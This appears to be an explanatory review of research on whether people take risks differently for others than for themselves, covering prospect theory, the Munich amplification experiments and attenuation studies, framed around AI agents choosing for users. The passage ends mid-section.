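# Taking Risks for Others: Gain and Loss Frames, and What They Mean for AI Agents That Choose for Users

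## Choosing under risk for oneself and for someone else

People often make risky choices that affect someone else. Doctors choose treatments for patients, fund managers invest other people's savings, and people book restaurants for their friends' birthdays. Psychologists and economists have asked for decades whether people treat these risks the same way they treat their own. The question now also matters to people who build AI agents, which are programs that carry out complex tasks for a user with little supervision.

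Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two people, Nate and Kate, choosing where to have dinner. Both value a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre old one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table there, while they are certain to get one at the old restaurant. Although they agree on the values and the odds, Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the old one. An AI assistant choosing for either of them would therefore also need to know that person's attitude to risk. A human friend would need to know this too, and may treat risk differently when booking for them than when choosing his own dinner.

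The decider is the person who makes a choice, the recipient is the person who gets its outcome, and a self–other difference is any gap between what people choose for themselves and what they choose for a recipient. Researchers disagree about whether this difference exists and what form it takes. People who choose for themselves tend to be cautious about likely gains and bold about likely losses, which is called the gain–loss pattern. In two laboratory experiments in Munich, Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, found signs that this pattern gets stronger when a recipient is involved (amplification). Ziegler and Tunney (2015), in *Who's been framed?*, found that it gets weaker (attenuation). The meta-analysis by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, gives some support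 to attenuation in decisions about money, while Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, found no consistent difference among Norwegian professionals. Other studies suggest a uniform shift towards caution or towards boldness, whether gains or losses are at stake.

### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, give the example of an 85% chance of winning $1,000 and a 15% chance of winning nothing. Its expected value is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850, yet a large majority of people would rather have $800 for sure. When the amounts are losses instead, most people prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800, although the gamble costs them $50 more on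 average.

A person is risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble of equal expected value, risk seeking if they prefer the gamble, and risk neutral if they are indifferent between the two. A finer measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as a given gamble. If a gamble with an expected value of €6 is worth only €5 to you, you are risk averse about it. When a gamble involves losses, a risk averse person accepts a sure loss larger than the gamble's expected loss to avoid it.

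Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic explanation of risk aversion in 1738. Each additional sum of money adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, so a sure $800 is worth more to them than an 80% chance of $1,000. This explains caution over gains, but Bernoulli applied the principle to a person's total wealth, which implies that people should be cautious over losses too, and most are not.

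### Prospect theory in numbers

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, starts from gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put the theory into the form that most later work uses. It has two parts. A value function converts an amount of money x into subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

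v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

A weighting function converts a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is then worth w(p) × v(x). With the exponent 0.88, each extra euro gained or lost counts a little less than the last. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones, so a 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.19 and a 90% chance gets about 0.71.

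Suppose a person is offered an even chance of winning €12. The weight of a 50% gain is 0.42, and the value of €12 is 12^0.88 = 8.91, so the gamble has a value of 3.75. A sure amount of 3.75^(1/0.88), or about €4.49, has the same value. This is less than the gamble's expected value of €6, so the person is risk averse and would take a sure €5 over the gamble. Most of the gap comes from the probability weighting, since the gamble would be worth only €5.05 even with a straight-line value function.

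For an even chance of losing €12, the weight is 0.45, and the same steps make the gamble equivalent to a sure loss of about €4.89. That is less bad than a sure loss of €6, so the person gambles. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 does not affect this result, because it multiplies both the gamble and the sure loss and cancels out. Writers on self–other differences do not always distinguish loss aversion from the other parts of the model. Mayiwar, for instance, attributes people's greater willingness to gamble in loss frames to loss aversion, but in the 1992 formulas it comes from the curvature and the weights.

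Loss aversion matters when a single gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. Under the formulas, someone who faces an even chance of losing €10 needs a possible gain of about €27 to accept. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested asked for proportionally less when questioned directly. Their median demand was $101 against a possible loss of $50, or about double. So the formulas are approximate even for the people they were based on. Researchers dispute how far loss aversion holds elsewhere. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, conclude that losses weigh more than gains in some settings but not others, and that the effect is more likely when the stakes are high or a safe option is presented as the status quo.

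In the even-chance examples, people are cautious with gains and bold with losses. The certainty equivalents for a €10 prize or penalty show that this pattern reverses at small probabilities, where people are bold with gains and cautious with losses.

| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning €10 | €1 | €1.48 | risk seeking |
| 90% chance of winning €10 | €9 | €6.79 | risk averse |
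| 10% chance of losing €10 | −€1 | −€1.34 | risk averse |
| 90% chance of losing €10 | −€9 | −€7.48 | risk seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern. Its low-probability rows cover choices such as buying lottery tickets or insurance, and the other two rows make up the gain–loss pattern.

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. At probabilities of 50% and above, all 25 were mostly risk averse for gains and mostly risk seeking for losses, and 22 of them showed the full fourfold pattern. Individual answers were noisy, however. For gambles repeated in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55. There was also no sign of a general trait of risk aversion, since a student's caution over likely gains barely predicted the same student's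 caution over unlikely losses.

*Reflecting on reflection* (2021) reports that controlled tests of the full reversal between gains and losses are scarce and their results mixed. In Munich, Pahlke and colleagues asked people who were choosing only for themselves to pick between a sure loss of €6 and an even chance of losing €12, the gamble worked out above. 60% took the sure loss, while 75% took the sure gain in the matching choice. People were therefore less risk averse with losses than with gains, but they were not risk seeking.

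The two €12 gambles also help distinguish the rival positions. Suppose a decider's own certainty equivalents are the €4.49 and €4.89 above.

- *Amplification:* both figures fall when the decider chooses for a recipient. The winning gamble is worth less than €4.49, and the decider will give up less than €4.89 of the recipient's money to avoid the losing one.
- *Attenuation:* both figures move up towards €6.
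- *Uniform caution:* the figure for the gain falls while the sure loss rises, because a cautious decider pays more to be rid of a gamble. Uniform boldness does the reverse.

An experiment with only likely gains therefore cannot distinguish amplification from general caution, or attenuation from general boldness. Much of the literature nonetheless tests only whether people take more or less risk for others. *Risk taking on behalf of others*, for example, sorts earlier studies by whether they found more risk taking for others, no difference, or more caution. It puts the Munich experiments in the last group, which fits their results for likely gains but leaves out their results for losses. It also counts a 2010 study by Bolton and Ockenfels as evidence of caution, while Pahlke and colleagues report that the same study found no significant difference. Counting the studies in each group is therefore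 not much help here, even setting aside differences in how they were run.

### The same outcomes in different words

The term "framing" covers two different ways of comparing gains with losses. The first changes only the description of the options. The standard example is the Disease Problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the sure option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance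 that 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

But if 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two groups faced identical programmes. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, a change of choice that comes from wording alone. In prospect theory, the wording moves the reference point. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count down. Kahneman and Tversky treat the result as a failure of invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. They add that people who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to be cautious in one version and bold in the other, and also wanted to be consistent.

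The second kind of comparison changes the outcomes themselves, not just the wording. In another problem from the 1981 article, 84% of respondents preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. A person who is $240 richer is in a different position from one who is $750 poorer, so it isn't illogical to feel differently about risk in the two cases. Kahneman and Tversky grant that people are entitled to their own values here.

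They do show that this entitlement can be expensive. The respondents made both choices together, and 73% picked the sure gain and the gamble over losses. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When a separate group of 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

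Many studies of self–other differences test only the second kind of comparison. Pahlke and colleagues compared chances to win money with chances to lose it. In their meta-analysis, Batteux and colleagues coded financial choices that involved winning money as gain frames and those that involved losing it as loss frames, whether or not anyone had varied the wording. A result reported by frame in their data may therefore not concern wording. Ziegler and Tunney ran a strict test. Their participants could gamble for all of a stake, such as £150, or take a sure part of it, which the screen described on some trials as keeping £100 and on others as losing £50. Mayiwar also ran a strict test, using versions of the Disease Problem rewritten for the workplace.

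The two kinds of comparison could easily give different results. A person choosing for someone else might be less swayed by the wording than when choosing for themselves, yet feel just as strongly about real losses.

### How the experiments differ

The most important difference in design is probably whether the decider also has money at stake. In a shared-payoff design, the decider and the recipient receive the same outcome. Pahlke and colleagues chose this design so that choices would not reflect a dislike of ending up with more or less than the other person. But the decider's own money remains at risk, so the experiment adds responsibility to an ordinary personal choice. Pahlke and colleagues also raise the objection that the decider is in effect playing for twice the amount, and people grow more cautious as the stakes rise. In an other-only design, the choice affects only the recipient,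 which removes the decider's personal stake and perhaps much of the feeling that goes with winning or losing.

Real financial agents often have a stake somewhere in between. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019) found that deciders without a bonus invested less for others than for themselves, whereas deciders who shared in the gains but not in the losses invested substantially more. A shared-payoff result and an other-only result that differ therefore do not necessarily contradict each other. The meta-analysis cannot determine how much of the disagreement this explains, because Batteux and colleagues did not include the decider's own stake among the six features they compared across studies.

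Experimenters must also decide whether the same people choose for themselves and for the recipient (a within-subjects design) or separate groups do (a between-subjects design). Of the 78 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, 44 come from within-subjects designs and 34 from between-subjects designs. Using the same people keeps individual differences in taste from affecting the comparison, but participants may guess what the study is about and exaggerate the contrast, or may just choose in the second half as they did in the first. The Munich team used separate groups to avoid that exaggeration. Ziegler and Tunney had everyone do both, but varied the order and told nobody about the second half until the first was over.

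Stakes can be real or hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat fee and argued that real payment seldom changes the broad conclusions about simple gambles. But their argument concerns people choosing for themselves, and a hypothetical recipient may affect choices differently from a hypothetical prize. Hypothetical questions can cover pensions, redundancies or deaths, whereas real payments in this literature tend to be very small, often in single digits, and real losses are hard to arrange. In Munich, participants who made a loss could pay it on the spot or work it off in the laboratory at €5 per half hour.

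The recipient also varies, and may be an anonymous stranger, a friend or relative, a client, or a group. A decider who knows the recipient can try to choose as that person would, but a decider choosing for a stranger knows little about what that person would choose. The decider's task matters too. Predicting what someone would choose, or advising them, is different from choosing on their behalf, so Batteux and colleagues excluded studies of prediction and advice from their analysis.

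Finally, the decider may or may not have to answer for the choice. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a motive for caution that is unrelated to what the patient wants. Most of the experiments leave out this accountability, and too few have varied it for the meta-analysis to test its effect. In Munich, the recipients recorded whether each choice satisfied them, but the deciders knew that they would never see the ratings and that the ratings would have no consequences.

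## The Munich experiments: a stronger gain–loss pattern for others

Support for amplification comes mainly from two experiments that Pahlke and colleagues ran at the University of Munich. In both, some participants chose only for themselves, while others chose in a shared-payoff design with an anonymous recipient elsewhere in the laboratory.

### Forty choices at even odds

Experiment I had 144 participants. A third of them chose for themselves, and the rest formed fixed pairs of a decider and a recipient, which put 48 people in each role. Each person who chose made 40 choices, in random order, between a safer option and a gamble with even odds. There were eight types of choice, each at five stake levels from €2 to €10. The table gives the amounts at the €6 level and shows how often people choosing for themselves took the safer option across all five levels.

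| Type of choice | Safer option | Gamble at even odds | Took the safer option for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gain | win €6 | win €12 or nothing | 73% |
| Higher sure amount | win €7.50 | win €12 or nothing | 91% |
| Lower sure amount | win €4.50 | win €12 or nothing | 32% |
| All amounts raised | win €9 | win €15 or €3 | 57% |
| Two gambles | win €9 or €3 at even odds | win €12 or nothing | 80% |
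| Mixed | nothing | win €6 or lose €6 | 80% |
| Large gain or small loss | win €6 | win €15 or lose €3 | 67% |
| Loss | lose €6 | lose €12 or nothing | 63% |

Of the 40 choices, 25 involved only gains and five involved only losses. Pahlke and colleagues limited the number of loss choices for ethical reasons, because a full set would probably have made many participants lose money overall. At the end, the computer drew three rounds for payment, the same three for both members of a pair. Participants earned €22.49 on average, including €4 for turning up. Only two finished with a loss, and both had been choosing for themselves. So for nearly everyone, a "loss" only reduced their other winnings, which may feel different from handing over one's own money.

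The Munich team estimated how much responsibility for a recipient changed the probability of choosing the safer option, controlling for the decider's sex and for differences between the two options in expected value and spread. With gains, responsibility raised the probability by 7.8 percentage points (standard error 3.8). With losses, its effect was 10.4 points lower (standard error 5.0), so responsibility reduced the probability by about 2.6 points. That last figure is approximate because effects in this kind of statistical model do not add up exactly.

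This evidence for "bolder in losses" is weaker than the phrase suggests. The difference between the effects on gains and losses (the interaction) is statistically significant, but the fall of 2.6 points is not, so responsibility may have had no effect on choices over losses. The significant estimates are each about 2.1 standard errors from zero, only just past the usual threshold of 1.96.

The word "bolder" also needs qualifying, because 63% of the people choosing for themselves took the sure loss, and a shift of two or three points from there still leaves most deciders on the cautious side. However, the gap between gains and losses did grow. People choosing for themselves were about 9 points less likely to take the safer option with losses than with gains, and responsible deciders were about 20 points less likely. "Amplification" is a fair description of this wider gap, but it is less apt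 if it means that people's existing attitudes become more extreme, because these participants' own attitude to losses was, if anything, mildly cautious.

Pahlke and colleagues described the loss result more cautiously over time. They reported "an increase in risk seeking under responsibility" with losses in their 2010 working paper, and wrote much the same in a 2012 version. In the 2015 journal article, they reported "slightly more risk seeking" and stated that the shift does not differ significantly from zero. The estimates themselves hardly changed. Pahlke's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Four Essays on Risk, Incentives, and Markets*, gives estimates from the same experiment of 8.0 points for gains and 10.6 points for the interaction. Anyone who knows the study only from its early versions will think the loss result is stronger than the data justify.

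With mixed gambles, the Munich team found no sign that responsibility increased loss aversion, which was already strong among people choosing for themselves. The effect of responsibility also did not differ detectably between men and women, although women took the safer option more often overall.

### Why would deciders be more careful with gains?

Pahlke and colleagues checked whether deciders were simply trying to please recipients they thought of as cautious. They asked participants to rank themselves against the other people in their session of 24, from 1 (among the four most risk-loving) to 6 (among the four most risk averse). Responsible deciders placed themselves at 4.17 on average, on the cautious side of the middle, so they tended to think others were bolder than themselves. If they had wanted to please their recipients, they should have gambled more over gains, but they gambled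 less. Pahlke and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment with couples by Bateman and Munro, in which some people chose the less risky option for their partner even after correctly predicting that the partner would prefer the riskier one.

Another explanation is an unwritten rule that people should be careful with other people's money. A decider could follow this norm even while knowing that the recipient would gamble. The norm accounts for the gain result, but it should also make people pay more to avoid risky losses, and deciders showed no such tendency. There could be separate norms for gains and losses, but Pahlke and colleagues call this ad hoc. That seems right, since a separate norm for each case could explain almost anything.

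The objection that the decider is playing for twice the money is more serious, because in Experiment I, caution over gains grew with the amounts. People choosing for themselves showed no reliable risk aversion when the sure gain was €2, but a great deal when it was €10. With losses, caution did not clearly rise with the stakes. Doubling the money should therefore produce more caution with gains and little change with losses, which is almost exactly what happened.

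The prospect theory formulas from 1992 do not include this effect. Doubling every amount in a choice multiplies the value of each option by 2^0.88, so the preference stays the same. The objection rests on how people have behaved in experiments, including this one, so a theorist cannot dismiss it by citing the formulas.

Pahlke and colleagues preferred a fourth explanation, the amplification hypothesis. In their version, responsibility amplifies the whole fourfold pattern, so people deciding for others should also become bolder with unlikely gains and more cautious with unlikely losses. At even odds, this is hard to distinguish from the effect of doubled stakes. With a small chance of a gain, however, amplification predicts more risk-taking, while doubled stakes and a norm of caution both predict less.

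### Long odds and short odds

Experiment II used that difference. The team recruited 180 people, and again a third chose alone while the rest were in pairs. Each decision-maker made ten choices. Five were between a 10% chance of €10 and a sure amount of €0.80, €1, €1.20, €1.50 or €2. The other five were between a 90% chance of €10 and a sure amount of €7, €8, €8.50, €9 or €9.50. One choice counted for payment. There were no losses this time, because real gains are easier to arrange.

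Choices clearly followed the usual pattern. Only about 27% of deciders took a sure €1 over the 10% chance, though the two have the same expected value, while 99% took a sure €9 over the 90% chance. With the 90% chance, responsibility raised the probability of taking the sure amount by 10.7 points (standard error 5.8). With the 10% chance, the effect was 13.5 points lower (standard error 6.8), so responsibility lowered that probability by about 2.8 points. This decrease, like the one for losses in Experiment I, does not differ significantly from zero.

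The table sets the results of both experiments beside the changes in safer choices that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Choice | Norm of caution | Doubled stakes | Amplification | Estimated change in safer choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains at even odds | more | more | more | up 7.8 points |
| Losses at even odds | more | little change | fewer | down about 2.6 points, not significant |
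| 90% chance of a gain | more | more | more | up 10.7 points, borderline |
| 10% chance of a gain | more | more | fewer | down about 2.8 points, not significant |

The last row counts against both rival explanations. If deciders were following a general norm of caution, or reacting to twice the money, they should have chosen the sure amount over the 10% chance more often. Other experiments have found that people become more cautious with larger stakes even at such low probabilities. Pahlke and colleagues conclude that their result discredits the norm of caution and rules out the effect of larger stakes.

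That conclusion seems reasonable about a uniform norm, but it does not establish amplification. Amplification would require responsible deciders to take more risk than people choosing for themselves in the two cases where the hypothesis predicts it, and the team found no reliable shift in either. People may instead be more careful with a likely gain when someone else shares it, and otherwise choose much as they would for themselves. This simpler explanation fits all four estimates just as well, and the experiments cannot distinguish it from weak amplification.

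Two further details weaken the case. The 10.7-point effect with the 90% chance is significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second analysis gives an effect of 21.7 points, significant at the usual 5% level, but it includes extra terms for sex and earlier earnings, so that figure applies only to men who had earned nothing in an unrelated experiment run just beforehand. Also, neither experiment tested unlikely losses, although the article's introduction includes them in its summary of the pattern, with responsible deciders becoming more cautious. In his dissertation, Pahlke acknowledges the missing case and says that the team had not fully proved the hypothesis.

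Pahlke and colleagues accept that the effects are small, but argue that they are a lower bound. The recipient was a stranger, and deciders who departed from their own preferences to suit the recipient paid for it with their own money. Comparing separate groups also made a difference harder to detect. If this argument is right, the effect should be larger when the decider has a named recipient and no personal stake. This is plausible, but the earlier studies they review do not consistently support it. When only the recipient's money was at risk, Reynolds and co-authors found more caution than in personal choices, while Chakravarty and co-authors found less. Humphrey and Renner (2011), in *The Social Costs of Responsibility*, found no evidence that responsibility for other people's money changed risk preferences in a lottery task.

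### Did recipients want a stronger shift?

Recipients rated the choices in both experiments, and their ratings from Experiment I give an idea of what they would have liked.

| Outcomes at stake | Satisfied when the decider took the safer option | Satisfied when the decider gambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 87% | 59% |
| Losses only | 72% | 60% |
| Mixed | 92% | 33% |
| Large gain or small loss | 80% | 44% |

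Pahlke and colleagues read these ratings as general support for how deciders behaved, and add that, if anything, recipients found the shift too weak. This makes sense for gains, where deciders had moved towards safe choices and recipients were much happier with safe choices than with gambles.

It does not hold for losses. Recipients who wanted more gambling over losses should have been more satisfied with gambles than with sure losses, but the sure losses scored 12 points higher. The article describes recipients as "dissatisfied" with safe choices over losses, although 72% of the ratings for those choices were favourable. Approval of gambling was practically the same for losses (60%) as for gains (59%), while approval of the safer option fell from 87% for gains to 72% for losses. Some recipients may simply have disliked being given a certain loss.

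Statistical adjustment does not settle whether recipients preferred safe or risky choices when losses were at stake, because the direction of the estimated difference depends on the controls. In the earlier analysis in Pahlke's dissertation, the coefficients put safe choices about 8 points ahead of gambles, or 3 points with more controls. In the journal article, which also adjusts for the spread of the outcomes, a similar sum of coefficients puts safe choices about 16 points behind. Neither version tests the difference directly.

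The ratings for gains have another weakness. Recipients judged only the option the decider took, and deciders tended to take a sure gain when the sure amount was generous. High satisfaction with safe choices therefore partly reflects good offers. Differences in generosity cannot explain the ratings for losses, because the sure loss always equalled the gamble's expected loss.

Experiment II better supports the authors' reading. When the chance of winning was 10%, recipients were generally pleased with a gamble if the sure alternative was small, and less pleased as it grew. When the two options had equal expected value, recipients' estimated satisfaction was about 13 points lower with the sure amount than with the gamble. The contrast is hard to judge for the 90% chance because hardly any deciders gambled when the sure amount was high. None gambled against a sure €9, and only one did against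 €9.50. Recipients may well have wanted deciders to take more risk with unlikely gains, but there is little sign that they wanted this with losses.

### Which part of the decision changes?

Vieider, the third member of the Munich team, returned to the question with Villegas-Palacio and colleagues in *Risk taking for oneself and others* (2016), which kept the shared-payoff design and fitted a structural model. Researchers use this kind of model to estimate separate parts of the decision, such as the curvature of the value function and the shape of the weighting function, from all of a group's choices together. Counting safe choices cannot separate these parts, since a decider may turn down a gamble either because extra money counts for less or because the odds feel worse.

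The curvature was the same whether people chose only for themselves or for a recipient as well, but the probability weights differed. People responsible for a recipient distorted very small and very large probabilities more, for both gains and losses. In the discussion-paper version, Vieider and colleagues describe this result as a stronger fourfold pattern. They also found lower loss aversion under responsibility, though only under some definitions of loss aversion.

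The 1992 formulas show how a change in the weights alone could have this effect. The weights equal the probabilities when the parameter γ is 1, and distort them more as γ falls. Suppose γ falls by 0.06, an arbitrary amount chosen for illustration, when a decider acts for a recipient. It then drops from 0.61 to 0.55 for gains and from 0.69 to 0.63 for losses. The certainty equivalents change as follows.

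| Gamble | For oneself | With the lower γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning €10 | €1.48 | €1.56 |
| 90% chance of winning €10 | €6.79 | €6.15 |
| 10% chance of losing €10 | −€1.34 | −€1.45 |
| 90% chance of losing €10 | −€7.48 | −€6.98 |

All four figures move in the direction of amplification. The decider asks for more to give up the unlikely gain and less to give up the likely one, and pays more to avoid the unlikely loss and less to avoid the likely one. But the likely gain falls in value by 64 cents, while the unlikely gain rises by only 8 cents. If responsibility works through the weights in roughly this way, Experiment II was poorly suited to detecting extra risk-taking at long odds, because the sure amounts in its list were 20 to 50 cents apart. Its null result for the 10% chance would then be only weak evidence for or against amplification.

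The follow-up is the best support for amplification because it extends the finding to losses at extreme probabilities, which the Munich experiments did not test. It is weaker evidence about even odds. Under the 1992 formula, a lower γ also reduces the weight of a 50% chance, but other weighting functions can bend more at the extremes without changing that weight. The follow-up therefore does not confirm the result of Experiment I. It is also not fully independent of the Munich work, because the two have an author in common and both use a shared-payoff design.

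Neither team has a firm explanation for why the weights would change. In 2010, Pahlke and colleagues suggested that people who feel responsible try to correct their own biases, in a direction that depends on what they believe those biases to be. A year later, Pahlke called this account highly unsatisfying in his dissertation, because researchers cannot observe such beliefs and could use them to justify any result after the fact. The journal article leaves the question open, but it rejects the idea that responsibility brings people closer to the standard theory of rational choice, in which a 10% chance counts for exactly 10%. If the structural estimates are right, responsible deciders move further from it.

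## Experiments in which gain and loss frames matter less for others

Ziegler and Tunney found that people moved closer to risk neutrality when someone else would get the money, whereas deciders in Munich who were responsible for someone else moved further from it when a gain was likely. Ziegler and Tunney tested 73 students in Nottingham and Lincoln. Each student chose for themselves and also for an anonymous participant, in choices that affected only that participant's winnings. The experimenters passed on those winnings in an envelope.

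In the trials Ziegler and Tunney analysed, the sure amount was worded as money kept or money lost, and it always equalled the gamble's expected value. For example, a student might choose between a sure £90 and a 60% chance of keeping £150. Stakes went up to £600, but the experimenters divided the total winnings by 4,000 before paying out, so a £600 stake was worth 15 pence.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, used real gains and losses. They gave Chinese undergraduates ¥30 (about $4.50) and offered them choices such as one between a sure ¥5 and a 20% chance of ¥25. On loss trials, the same amounts would come out of the ¥30. In their first study, 57 students chose for themselves and for a named stranger they would never meet. In the second, 82 students also chose for a close friend, whose contact details they supplied so the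 experimenters could pay the friend.

| Task and recipient | Gambled with gains | Gambled with losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-lose wording: self | 36% | 61% | 24 points |
| Keep-or-lose wording: stranger | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Real gains and losses, first study: self | 42% | 64% | 22 points |
| Real gains and losses, first study: stranger | 47% | 55% | 8 points |
| Real gains and losses, second study: self | 43% | 66% | 23 points |
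| Real gains and losses, second study: friend | 45% | 60% | 16 points |
| Real gains and losses, second study: stranger | 48% | 50% | 1 point |

(Rounding puts some gaps a point away from the difference between the percentages.)

In the wording task, the gap between frames was about six points (0.35 standard deviations) smaller when people chose for others. This narrowing is clearly significant, but the change within each frame is borderline (p = .04 for gains and .05 for losses). The effect was larger in the Chinese studies, especially with losses. Students gambled less with a friend's losses than with their own, and even less with a stranger's. With gains, their choices for a friend did not differ reliably from those for themselves or for a stranger.

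Inattention could also explain these figures. A risk-neutral decider might take each of two options with equal expected value about half the time, but so would a decider who isn't paying attention. If the British students had tossed a coin for 26% of their choices for the stranger and otherwise chosen exactly as they did for themselves, they would have gambled on 40.0% of gain trials and 58.1% of loss trials. They actually gambled on 39.9% and 57.9%.

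The same worry applies to the Chinese students, who gambled for the stranger about half the time in the second study. Zhang and colleagues describe how they paid out on choices for the participant and the friend, but mention no payment to the stranger. They did exclude students who strongly doubted that the choices for others were real. Trials with one clearly better option would help, since a careless decider would often get them wrong. Ziegler and Tunney included some such trials but left them out of their published percentages.

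### Loss aversion in mixed gambles

Other experiments test loss aversion, mostly with mixed gambles. *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (Polman, 2012) reports eight studies in which people were less loss averse when choosing for others. The tasks included exchanging gift cards, betting on coin tosses, and paying to improve social standing or avoid damage to it. The pattern also held when people were rewarded for making profitable choices for others.

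In *Economic Decisions for Others*, Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2014) asked 34 students in Lyon how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The students wanted 3.07 times the possible loss when choosing for themselves and 2.65 times when choosing for an unknown person supposedly waiting in another room. For a possible loss of €200, that is a gain of €614 for themselves and €530 for the other person. The amounts were hypothetical in practice, because every student received €20 whatever they chose.

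Lower loss aversion is a different result from a weaker gain–loss pattern. If the loss-aversion factor in the 1992 prospect theory formulas falls from 2.25 to 1.5 when a decider acts for a recipient, an even chance of winning €12 is still worth a sure gain of €4.49, and an even chance of losing €12 is still equivalent to a sure loss of €4.89, because the factor doesn't affect either value. But the gain the decider needs to accept a bet with even odds of winning that gain or losing €10 falls from about €27 to about €17. Loss aversion can also exist without the gain–loss pattern. Someone who used the true probabilities and gave every euro equal weight within gains and within losses would be risk neutral when only gains or only losses were possible, but with a factor of 2.25 would still need a possible gain of €22.50 to accept an even chance of losing €10.

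The two changes can have opposite effects on risk-taking. Lower loss aversion makes people more willing to accept a mixed gamble for someone else, while a weaker framing effect makes them less willing to gamble when every option is a loss. The findings that people take more risk for others when losses are possible and less when choosing among losses may therefore both be true.

Ziegler and Tunney, and Zhang and colleagues, nonetheless attribute their results to lower loss aversion. In the second Chinese study, students rated how happy or unhappy they would feel about each person's gains and losses. Losses outweighed gains by 0.56 points on a five-point scale when the money was their own, by 0.30 when it was the friend's, and not at all when it was the stranger's. These scores statistically accounted for some of the change in choices. They fit the gain trials if people treat the sure ¥5 as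 already theirs, since the gamble then puts it at risk. But if people treat the sure loss of ¥5 as settled, the gamble could also leave them better or worse off, and loss aversion should make them refuse it. Loss aversion therefore cannot explain both caution with gains and risk-taking with losses.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) ran the largest experiment on loss aversion, reported in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*. They drew participants at random from the Danish population and gave each decider 40 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, all at even odds. Losses were possible in only some of the choices. The table shows the average number of safer choices per decider in four separate groups, with 668 deciders in total.

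| Who receives the outcome | Safer choices, no losses possible | Safer choices, losses possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decider only | 10.50 | 10.71 |
| Decider and recipient (shared-payoff) | 10.53 | 9.75 |
| Recipient only (other-only) | 10.49 | 9.85 |
| Nobody (hypothetical) | 10.45 | 9.27 |

When losses were possible, people choosing only for themselves were the most cautious. In the raw data, they did not differ from the two groups with recipients at the 5% significance level (p = .07 and .11), but loss aversion was significantly lower in both of those groups when estimated with a structural model. In a version of the model with few controls, the estimated loss-aversion factor for a man under 35 is 1.75 when he chooses only for himself, 1.38 in the shared-payoff group and 1.34 in the other-only group.

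It is also 1.36 in the hypothetical group, which had no recipients, so it is harder to attribute the change to having a recipient. All three estimates use the same comparison group, the people choosing for themselves, so they aren't independent confirmations. If that group happened to be unusually cautious about losses, all three estimates would be too large.

Füllbrunn and Luhan (2017), in *Decision making for others*, criticised the Danish result for relying on one kind of statistical model, which leaves out probability weighting. They measured loss aversion more directly, with 142 participants in Nijmegen and Kleve split into three groups. Each person accepted or rejected even-chance gambles to win €6 or lose between €2 and €7. The median participant accepted losses of up to €4 when choosing alone, and the same when sharing the outcome with a recipient. In the other-only group, the median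 was €5, a significant difference, although only 35 people in that group gave usable answers.

The two experiments therefore had similar results when choices affected only the other person's payoff, but different results when the chooser shared the payoff. In a Lund University summary, the Danish study's co-author Erik Wengström suggests that people may sometimes do better by letting someone else choose, because loss aversion makes them turn down profitable investments. If Füllbrunn and Luhan are right, this would work only when the person choosing has no money of their own in the gamble.

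### Why deciders might react less

The usual explanation starts from the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which George Loewenstein and co-authors proposed in 2001. They argued that people respond to risk partly with fear and other emotions, which often override a more reasoned assessment when the two conflict. Fear of ending up with nothing makes a sure gain attractive, and dread of a sure loss makes a gamble attractive.

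People have less to fear from a choice when someone else will receive the outcome. They also tend to underestimate what the recipient would feel, which psychologists call an empathy gap. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do we become more cautious for others*, give the example of medical staff who undertreat pain because they are not the ones in pain. The gap should widen with psychological distance, meaning how remote the recipient seems, so a stranger's losses should affect the decider less than a friend's. As the feelings weaken, the decider relies more on calm assessment, and choices move towards expected value.

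A simple formula shows what this predicts:

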